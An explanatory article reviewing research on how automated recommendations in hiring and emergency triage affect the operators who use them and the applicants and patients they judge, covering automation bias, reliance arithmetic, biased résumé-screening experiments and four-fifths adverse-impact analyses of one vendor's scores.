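# Automated recommendations in hiring and medical triage: their effects on the people who decide and the people decided about

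## How a recommendation reaches a decision and a person

An automated recommendation in hiring or medical triage is a score, rank, flag or suggested action that software produces about a job applicant or patient. The software passes it to an operator, who makes or approves the decision. The operator may be a recruiter, nurse, doctor or claims reviewer. The applicant or patient is the person decided about. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, which emergency departments usually do by giving each arrival an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

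Employers turn to such software partly because of the volume of applications. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reported that firms now receive more applications than staff can handle in the traditional way, and that AI filters reject the vast majority. In a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources staff by SHRM, a professional body for the field, 39% said their organisations used AI somewhere in human resources and 27% said they used it in recruiting, where SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common uses. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in human resources. In a 2026 survey by Resume Genius, a résumé-writing company, nearly 80% of hiring managers said they used AI at some point in recruitment, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The surveys asked different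 questions, so a manager who drafts a job advert with a chatbot may count in one and not in the other. In US hospitals, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records in 2024, most often to estimate the risks facing patients already admitted.

### One application and one patient

A woman applies for an office job, and a man walks into an emergency department with stomach pain. Both are fictional, and the numbers in their examples are only illustrative.

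| Step | Job application | Emergency patient | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Her résumé and form answers; files of past applicants | His age, complaint, pulse and blood pressure; records of past visits | Person decided about: gaps and mistakes in the file enter here |
| Score | 68 out of 100 | 8% estimated chance of needing intensive care | Nobody yet |
| Threshold | "Recommend" starts at 70 | Level 2 starts at 10% | Person decided about: a small difference becomes a different recommendation |
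| Display | "Do not recommend", place 212 in a list of 400 | "Level 3" next to the box where the nurse enters a level | Operator |
| Decision | The recruiter rejects her or overrides | The nurse confirms level 3 or overrides | Operator and person decided about |
| Outcome | A rejection email, or an interview | A long wait, or a doctor within minutes | Person decided about |
| New data | The file goes into the archive as "rejected" | The visit goes into the archive with its level and result | Later applicants and patients |

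An override is a decision by the operator that departs from the recommendation.

Much of what happens to the person deciding and the person decided about depends on choices others made earlier. A model learns from past cases that somebody has labelled, and the label determines what a high score means. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer people live further from the office and get stuck in traffic, and people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the model will give them lower scores even where they do better work. Past decisions can also serve as labels. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program from its old admissions files, and the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background,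 as the human selectors had done. Likewise, if a triage model's label is whether the hospital admitted the patient, its scores will reflect the hospital's past admission habits.

An applicant's score can depend on which of two similarly accurate models produced it. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models for a selective US university, using the same inputs and method but slightly different historical data. The models were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different deciles (tenths of the ranking). Our office applicant might well have scored 73 on another model that was just as accurate.

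If the threshold is 70, an applicant with 68 points and one with 71 get opposite recommendations, even though the model can barely distinguish them. The employer may have chosen 70 because it has time for thirty interviews, a reason unrelated to either applicant. A triage system with five acuity levels needs four such cut-offs. Some hiring systems also apply the threshold without a person reviewing each case. In the Resume Genius survey, 19% of the managers said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that people set, and 6% said it can advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

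Where an operator remains, a recommendation influences them through the display, including the order of the list, since a recruiter who stops reading at place 100 never opens the file at place 212. The strength of this influence has to be measured in each setting, and it can be close to zero. Lee and colleagues studied a university where admissions officers saw a decile from 1 to 10 next to each of 19,545 applications. They randomised which of the two models produced the decile. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers were trained staff who read whole files, and no threshold advanced or eliminated anyone. Every officer saw a score, so the experiment does not show whether having one at all changed how they worked.

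After the decision, the hospital will usually find out whether the man with stomach pain was seriously ill, but the employer never finds out how the rejected woman would have done the job. The next hiring model is then trained on records that list her only as rejected.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. The idea comes from aviation research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through flight scenarios in which the automation could mislead them. In their account, pilots used the automation's cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information and thinking it through, which leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a worsening patient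 because no alert appeared. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a nurse enters level 4 because the screen suggests it, even though the same record shows dangerously low blood pressure.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 students who flew simulated flights on a computer. The flights included 100 events, such as a gauge moving into a red zone, and half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They estimated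 the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, so too much faith in the aid does not explain their errors well.

People with the aid still did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. The gain came from the 88 events on which the aid worked properly. More than half of the errors people made with the aid fell on the 12 events on which it failed. If each event were a patient, fewer patients would suffer an error with the aid, but some of those who did would not have suffered one without it.

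*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what happened in a case, whatever the cause. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but a doctor can also check everything carefully and still accept incorrect advice because the case is hard.

One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a term from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played an admissions officer forecasting how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen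 it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake. However, their participants made a single choice for ten forecasts, whereas a recruiter can accept or reject each recommendation separately.

The National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* describes a meta-analysis by Lu, Qin and colleagues of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment, and to avoid it otherwise. Job applicants and patients often want personal treatment, so on this theory they would tend to avoid AI in hiring and triage.

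### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases and each case has two options, such as interview or reject. The operator accepts right advice with probability *a* and wrong advice with probability *w*. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so the accuracy of operator and tool together is

joint accuracy = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *w*)

An operator who accepts every recommendation has *a* = *w* = 1 and is right in 90% of cases, the same as the tool. An operator with *a* = 0.95 and *w* = 0.8 is right in 87.5%, which is worse than the tool alone. In 1,000 cases, this second operator rejects 45 correct recommendations and catches only 20 of the 100 wrong ones. With *a* = 0.98 and *w* = 0.3, the operator is right in 95.2% of cases.

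These operators differ in how selectively they override the tool. To be more accurate than a tool that is right 90% of the time, an operator must reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate at which they reject right advice. For a tool of accuracy *p*, this ratio must exceed *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 3 at 75% accuracy and 99 at 99%, so a more accurate tool is harder for a human reviewer to improve on.

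People often fall short of the ratio. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the tool was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so *a* was about 0.72 and *w* about 0.61. They rejected wrong advice only 1.4 times as readily as right advice, but needed a factor of three to do as well as they would have by accepting everything. They accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have got right by always accepting. More detailed displays with explanations raised their share from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because participants accepted more of both right and wrong advice, not because they got better at telling them apart.

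*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors with access to it 76%, and doctors without it 74%. Doctors with access therefore gained little of the model's 18-point advantage over unaided doctors. AI support helped more in narrower detection tasks. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez also covers, it raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

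Under-reliance on AI can cause more errors than over-reliance, though public worry centres on the latter. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with the person and was right, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they rejected its answer in 80%. By these figures, rejecting good advice led to about 14 errors in every hundred decisions, and following bad advice led to fewer than three. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering quiz questions with AI help, also found under-reliance more frequent than over-reliance, at 3.9% against 1.7%.

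Other results suggest the opposite. On the hard items in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's answers adopted more than half of the wrong ones, and the students in Skitka's study followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions. The difference probably depends partly on whether people have their own view before they get the advice. The students were busy steering with a joystick, and a triage nurse on a crowded night may be more like them than like a dermatologist studying one photograph.

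Berger and colleagues tested an alternative to showing the operator the AI's advice. The operator and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This outperformed showing the advice directly in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. However, between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person, who caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who received its advice directly.

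An employer or hospital cannot judge its staff's performance by the share of recommendations they accept. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with a tool that is right two thirds of the time and an operator who accepts two thirds of its advice. Their joint accuracy is 100% if the operator overrides only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if the operator overrides only correct ones.

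The accuracy figures of 87.5% and 95.2% do not show who the errors affect. The better operator above still makes 48 errors in 1,000 cases. If those cases are job applicants, 200 of them belong to one ethnic group, and all 48 errors affect that group, its error rate is 24% and everyone else's is zero. Accuracy also weights all errors equally, so seeing a patient too early counts the same as making a patient with a ruptured appendix wait too long.

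### Accountability and contestability

Accountability concerns who must explain the decision and repair the damage when one of those errors occurs. Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to learn of the decision, challenge it and have it changed. A system can have one without the other. A hospital may review a triage error thoroughly and discipline the nurse, while the patient never learns that software proposed the triage level. An employer may reconsider any application on request, while its recruiters and its software supplier blame each other for the original mistake.

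Software complicates accountability by involving more parties. Sánchez notes that an identifiable licensed clinician answers for unaided clinical reasoning, while responsibility for algorithmically supported reasoning is spread across developers, deployers and users. The usual remedy, which the European AI Act also prescribes for high-stakes uses, is to have a person oversee the result. But an operator who always agrees with the software weakens accountability and makes decisions harder to contest, because they have no reasons of their own to give and an appeal to them produces the same recommendation. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that operators may defer in this way because they lack the time, context or skill to judge the individual case, or because they want to limit their own responsibility.

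An outside observer can't easily tell whether a person relied on a recommendation or independently agreed with it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that their own choice would have been different, and leaves it undefined where the two match. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise examines whether the advice changed the user's initial decision. To measure this, most hiring and triage records would need an extra entry for the person's own decision, made before the recommendation appears. Without that entry, a recruiter who agreed with the recommendation 400 times out of 400 could have read the files carefully and reached the same conclusions, or never opened them.

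## What reviewers do when résumé recommendations are racially biased

Researchers can more easily tell whether people rely on a recommendation or merely agree with it by controlling the recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen résumés with a simulated AI that favoured White candidates, candidates of another race, or neither. Across 1,526 scenarios, people chose the two groups about equally often when they saw no advice or neutral advice. When the advice favoured one group, they mostly chose candidates from that group.

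### The résumé experiment

The scenarios covered 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs paying roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as sales engineer, nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst. The other eight, such as housekeeper, home health aide and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000. In each scenario a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for interview.

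Two of the résumés belonged to White men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant). These four men were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose and catch participants who were not reading. Participants chose three candidates, so anyone who avoided the fifth had to take two from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues measured how often White candidates got two of the three places, which they call a preference for White candidates.

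ChatGPT wrote the work histories. Forty other people rated them without names attached, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings for each occupation. They signalled race through names and through roles such as treasurer of an Asian student union.

A green tick marked each candidate the AI recommended, and a red cross marked the others. Every participant worked through four scenarios, the first without recommendations. The other three came in random order and had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The neutral ones ticked one candidate from each group, and the severely biased ones ticked only the two candidates from one group. The rates for moderate bias came from a simulation in which three existing language models ranked the résumés by how closely they matched the job description. White candidates made up about 74% of the top tenth for high-status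 jobs and 77% for low-status jobs. For some participants, the simulated AI favoured white candidates at those rates, and for the rest it favoured the other group at the same rates.

| Recommendations | Rate of favouring White candidates (high / low status) | Probability of a majority-White choice, high-status jobs | Probability of a majority-White choice, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.493 | 0.414 |
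| Neutral | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.488 | 0.537 |
| Moderately pro-White | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Severely pro-White | 1 / 1 | 0.904 | 0.848 |
| Moderately pro-non-White | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Severely pro-non-White | 0 / 0 | 0.093 | 0.138 |

For high-status jobs, moderate bias towards White candidates raised the probability of a majority-White choice from 0.493 to 0.750, and severe bias raised it to 0.904. Moderate and severe bias in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.250 and 0.093, respectively. People therefore followed recommendations that contradicted the usual stereotype about race and status as readily as those that matched it.

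These probabilities are per scenario, and an individual candidate's chances were different. Where the probability was 0.904, each White candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview, and each of his equally qualified competitors had about a 55% chance. Under moderate bias, the chances were about 88% and 63%. If race had played no part, each of the four would have had a 75% chance.

The scenario without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between it and later scenarios. This is a minor worry, because the neutral scenario came in random order and gives almost the same baseline for high-status jobs. Some of the moderate effects are less certain. The drop from 0.488 under neutral advice to 0.250 narrowly missed statistical significance, though the drop from 0.493 without advice was significant. Wilson and colleagues also discarded 345 of the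 2,300 scenarios because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first wave of participants.

### Why the match with moderate bias matters

Official guidance on hiring software, like the European AI Act, relies on human reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. Most employers that use such software seem to have them. The University of Washington's account of the study cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review.

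In the experiment, human review did not detectably reduce a moderate bias. The simulated AI favoured White candidates for high-status jobs at a rate of 74%, and people did so at a rate of 75%. A larger study might find a small difference, but these results don't suggest a large one. People departed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, in roughly one scenario in ten for high-status jobs and one in seven for low-status jobs. The bias was easy to see in those scenarios because both ticked candidates were of the same race.

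Moderate bias is much harder for the operator to see. Each participant encountered it in only one scenario. Even a recruiter who filled four vacancies and noticed that the software had favoured White candidates in three of them would have little evidence of bias, because a fair coin lands heads at least three times in four throws 31% of the time. Detecting the bias takes a record of many recommendations and the candidates' races, which an employer or software supplier can compile but a person looking at five résumés cannot. An earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, which Wilson and colleagues cite, used software that favoured German or Turkish candidates. People relied on it less once they noticed the bias, but that helps only when the bias is noticeable.

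Wilson and Caliskan, two of the researchers, conclude in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025) that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. They call for laws that cover unintended discrimination and more money for impact assessments. Their evidence supports the conclusion about human review well when the bias is moderate. An employer that relies on its recruiters to filter out moderate bias has no good reason to think they are doing so.

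### People who thought the advice was poor

After the task, about half of the participants rated the recommendations as good. When the recommendations severely favoured non-White candidates, even participants who rated them as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs than with no AI. The drop in the whole sample was 40 points.

The direction of the bias mattered more among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to their decisions. Their choices shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched the stereotype, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status jobs, but by 49 points when it went against the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise the familiar kind of bias more easily and discount it.

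This part of the analysis was exploratory. Each person gave one rating after seeing three sets of recommendations, so "poor" may apply to only one of them. Still, recruiters' low opinion of the software should not reassure a manager, because it may have no effect on whom they invite.

One possible remedy, taking an implicit association test before screening résumés, has received more credit than the data support. Some participants, chosen at random, took the test before screening, and the rest took it afterwards. The test, which many employers use in bias training, measures how quickly a person sorts faces or surnames together with words such as "competent" and "unskilled". Faster sorting of one pairing is taken as a sign of a stronger mental association. According to the university's account, bias dropped 13% when participants took the test first.

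Wilson and colleagues found a significant interaction, meaning that the gap between choices for high-status and low-status jobs depended on whether people took the test first. None of the direct comparisons between groups was significant. The 13% figure describes a trend: people who had taken the test first favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs 13.0 points more often and Hispanic candidates 12.7 points more often. For Asian candidates, the change was instead a 12.6-point fall in preference for them in low-status jobs. These figures average over scenarios with and without biased advice, so even if the effect is real, it may be a general shift away from stereotyped choices rather than greater resistance to biased recommendations. The result justifies a dedicated trial, but employers could not yet rely on the test as a safeguard.

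### Whether the ticks only broke ties

The most serious problem in applying these results to real recruiters is that participants could follow the advice without choosing worse candidates. With four similar candidates and three places, they had to leave out someone who deserved an interview, and a green tick may have been the only reason on the screen to prefer one man to another. If so, participants used the ticks to break ties, and the experiment shows how people choose when they are indifferent. Unlike experiments with incorrect medical advice, it cannot show over-reliance.

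Participants also had some reason to trust the ticks. The instructions introduced the software as a new tool to help with hiring decisions and did not mention bias. The unqualified candidate never received a tick, so on every screen the recommendation was right about the one case anyone could check.

The objection weakens the claim that the software overrode people's judgment. Wilson and Caliskan describe the shift as a threat to autonomy because they assume that choices made without AI reflect people's own beliefs and values. But an even split between equally good candidates may not reflect any view, and reviewers who have no view give up little autonomy by accepting a suggestion.

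It does much less to excuse what happens to the applicants. A man who loses a tie because of his race still loses an interview because of it. Near-ties are also common around any threshold, and a single tool can break them all in the same direction, whereas several recruiters with different habits might not.

This design cannot show what reviewers do when the favoured candidate is clearly worse. A follow-up could lower the quality of the recommended résumés step by step and record when reviewers stop accepting them. Even here, the résumés were only approximately matched in quality, since each work history received about five ratings and the four chosen for home health aide still differed considerably.

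Another weakness is that the participants were online workers who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes of filling jobs that did not exist. No colleague would have to work with the person they picked, and no rejected applicant could complain. Having hired or managed people before made no detectable difference to their choices, but the largest group (39%) described that experience as small. Only other studies can show whether people who recruit for a living behave the same way.

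### Professional recruiters with better and worse tools

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, 12 for practice and 32 that counted, and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from data on people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which applicants were good enough. The experiment varied how accurate the recommendations were, but not whom they favoured. Recruiters had either no tool or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with a tool knew from the instructions how accurate it was.

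Dell'Acqua tested whether a better tool could lead to worse decisions. In the formal model behind the experiment, a recruiter can either check a candidate thoroughly, which takes effort, or follow the recommendation. Checking is worth the effort only if the recommendation leaves enough doubt. A more accurate tool leaves doubt in fewer cases, so the recruiter checks less often and misses some errors that a check would have caught. The danger comes from tools that are accurate enough for the recruiter to skip some checks but not accurate enough to make checking unnecessary.

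The recruiters adjusted to the quality of the tool, following the better imperfect tool in 74% of cases and the weaker one in 53%. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 19 for those with the better tool and 20 for those without any. The weaker tool therefore slowed recruiters down, while the better one hardly changed their speed. The number of times they clicked to see more information, a second measure of effort, differed little.

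The effect on accuracy is less certain. Recruiters were right in 72.3% of cases without a tool, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the better one, and the one-point gap between the tools could easily be chance. The weaker tool's lead reached even borderline significance only on a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the instructions differed in tone as well as in the stated accuracy. Recruiters were told that the better tool had been performing "very well" and the weaker one "well", and this wording alone might have changed how carefully they worked. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more hopeful about the difference in time.

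Collins also points out that recruiters with the better tool were about eleven percentage points less accurate than the tool itself. In every hundred applications, they must have rejected about eleven more right recommendations than wrong ones. Even recruiters with the perfect tool, who were told it was more than 99% accurate, followed it only 85% of the time. This is under-reliance, which doesn't fit the paper's title well. In the model, a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

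Experience did not solve this. Recruiters who reported considerable experience gained more than the others from the weaker tool but less from the perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people departing from recommendations more readily, which helps only when the recommendations are poor enough.

These professionals had money at stake, assessed candidates who really differed, and rejected a good deal of advice, so they probably would not copy a biased tool as closely as Wilson and colleagues' participants did. But overriding a tool often does not necessarily remove its bias. If a tool favours the White candidate in 74% of pairs and a recruiter reverses 26% of its recommendations at random, the recruiter's decisions would still favour the White candidate in about 62% of pairs. To remove the rest of the bias, the recruiter would have to know which recommendations to reverse.

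### When the bias comes from the managers

Overrides can also introduce a bias that the recommendations did not have. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using job applications and employment records from the company's transition between the two. The company had hoped for a more diverse staff, but algorithmic recruitment reduced diversity. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute this mainly to how managers and the algorithm worked together, not to bias in the algorithm.

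Bursell described the process in an interview for Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*. Applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about mandatory requirements and took a personality test. Some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each applicant met the requirements and listed the qualified ones for the recruiting managers. Applicants with non-European-sounding names did no worse on the tests and appeared on the list in proportion to their numbers, but the managers disproportionately dropped them when choosing whom to interview. The managers invited women on the list in proportion to their numbers.

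In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people with neutral recommendations chose evenly, but these managers did not, even though their list was proportionate. This may be because volunteers in a study take more care to appear fair than managers filling shifts in a shop, though neither study tests this.

It is also unclear why the same company's managers chose a more diverse group when they ran the whole process themselves. Bursell thinks recruiters may have their own ways of creating diversity in the traditional process, even if these are not strictly based on merit, and a finished list may leave less room for them. The study compares outcomes and does not include the managers' reasons. Applicants were not randomly assigned to the two processes, so other differences between them may also have contributed. A check of the algorithm's list would have found it fair while applicants with non-European-sounding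 names were losing interviews at the next step.

A recommendation and the reviewer's own prejudice can both influence a decision. In the online experiment reported in *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025), participants rated candidates for a leadership post in electrical engineering. Higher AI scores raised their ratings of a candidate's competence and likeability, and lower scores reduced them. The same high score helped men more than women.

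Outside hiring, human discretion has widened some racial gaps and narrowed others. Lee and colleagues cite a bail reform in Kentucky that set a default based on risk scores. Judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In Allegheny County, child-welfare staff screened calls with the help of a risk score. Their decisions reduced the gap between Black and white children in the share of cases taken up, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

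### Scores in a working admissions office

Lee and colleagues' experiment in US college admissions comes closest to a test of experts making real decisions. Officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, which disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score instead of the lower raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the résumé experiment, moderate bias shifted choices by about 25 points.

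The admissions result is less conclusive than these two numbers make it look. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect reaches about 1.1 percentage points. The data therefore do not rule out that a higher score improved an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter. However, the effect was not consistently larger when the models disagreed more, and there was no sign of an effect among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model. Those applicants had the best chances of admission, so some effect should have appeared among them if a score mattered whenever a decision was close.

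The officers' task differed from the résumé task in nearly every respect that might matter. They read whole files and chose among applicants who were not interchangeable. The university presented the score as a rough signal of which files to read early or not overlook, and did not mark anyone with a tick or a cross. Where the models disagreed, their scores were about two tenths of the ranking apart on average, a much smaller contrast than between recommended and not recommended. Lee and colleagues varied none of these conditions, so they cannot tell which ones protected the applicants.

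They also cannot tell whether the officers largely ignored the score or gave it real weight but disregarded small differences. An employer would need to know which, because officers who ignore a score will not pass on its biases, but those who disregard only small differences could still be swayed by a score that places one group far below another.

The experiment did not include a score of that kind. One of the models gave slightly higher scores to applicants from underrepresented minorities, and this made no detectable difference to their admission. But both models were trained on the same university's past decisions. Any racial bias they shared would have been in both sets of scores, so comparing the two groups of applicants could not have revealed its effect.

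## One vendor's scores across 156 employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for racial disparities in recommendations from pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants for 156 employers. The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions. They include the software's recommendations, but not whom the employers interviewed or hired.

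### From games to a recommendation

Employers that used pymetrics sent applicants to its website to play 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as processing speed, altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. The software converted each person's play into a long list of numbers, called gameplay features. The models scored these features and used no résumé, name or race.

For each role, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the employer's current staff in that role from other people who had played the games. The positive examples were the gameplay features of at least 50 of these employees, and the negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics' database. Whether the classifier also identified people who would do the job well depended on which employees the employer chose as examples. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance to check this.

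The classifier scored each applicant between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend" and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Some employers saw finer categories, such as red, yellow and green, but the study uses only these two categories. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the threshold.

Pymetrics stored an applicant's features and reused them if the same person applied for another pymetrics position within 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a cold would be assessed on those results for every pymetrics position they applied for over almost eleven months.

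The reviewers in the résumé experiments saw every candidate, but at pymetrics' clients, a "do not recommend" probably meant that no recruiter looked at the application. Each position received an average of 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is reasonable at such volumes, but they could not observe what recruiters did. In research they cite on smaller applicant pools, people from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

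### The four-fifths calculation

US employment guidelines treat a selection process as having an adverse impact on a group when its selection rate is substantially lower than that of the most selected group. The usual test is the four-fifths rule, which uses this ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, the group with the highest rate. If a recommendation counts as selection, the ratio is 0.525 / 0.583 = 0.90, which is above 0.8. Pymetrics' own researchers had published a similar analysis of pooled data and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny.

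The significance requirement matters most for positions with few applicants. Suppose the software recommends 120 of 200 White applicants (60%) and 18 of 40 Black applicants (45%). The ratio is 0.75, but the difference between the rates is only 1.75 times its standard error, below the required 1.96. If the software instead recommended 45 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio would be the same, but the difference would be 2.46 standard errors and the position would show adverse impact.

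The guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact, before correction | Positions with adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to the positions in the previous column |
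|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Hundreds of tests will produce some significant differences by chance, so the correction sets a stricter standard. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions still flagged should be false alarms. The uncorrected figures still have some legal relevance because a regulator may investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

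Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions that remained after correction. If those positions had recommended them at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,513 of these applications would have passed. The number for Asian applicants is 29,320, because far more of them applied. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary for a general audience, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that figure is the share of their applications. A larger share of Black applicants, 30.7%, applied to at least one of these positions.

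The 82 positions where the test found a gap make up a tenth of the positions but account for a quarter of Black applicants' applications, partly because a gap is easier to confirm in a large applicant pool. These positions averaged nearly 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with at most about 170 at the other positions tested. Some positions with fewer applicants may have had equally large gaps that the test missed.

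Differences between men and women were much smaller, with adverse impact on women at 1.75% of positions and on men at 0.1%. About half of Black women applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women. This standard is stricter than the one for race or gender alone, because it compares Black women with whichever combination of race and gender did best at that position.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because it hides affected applicants and leaves many positions with too few people to test. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race perform differently in the games from those who do not.

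### How pooling hides a disparity

Disparities in different jobs can cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Suppose a vendor screens equal numbers of Black and White applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job. For the warehouse job, its software recommends 70% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants. For the finance job, it recommends 40% and 60%. The finance job has a ratio of 0.67 and fails the test, but the pooled rates are 55% and 60%, a ratio of 0.92. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) that they found roughly this pattern.

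Pooling can also hide a disparity when every job disadvantages the same group. Suppose a scoring system recommends 80% of White and 62% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 30% for a more selective job. The ratios of Black to White rates are 0.78 and 0.75, both below the four-fifths threshold. If half of White applicants and 90% of Black applicants apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled rates are 60% and 58.8%, and the ratio rises to 0.98.

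Grouping jobs by occupation does not solve the problem. For computer and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which just passes, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction. An employer that buys software based on a pooled audit therefore learns little about adverse impact in the job it wants to fill. Official guidance for New York City's audit law nevertheless appears to have auditors merge data from several employers.

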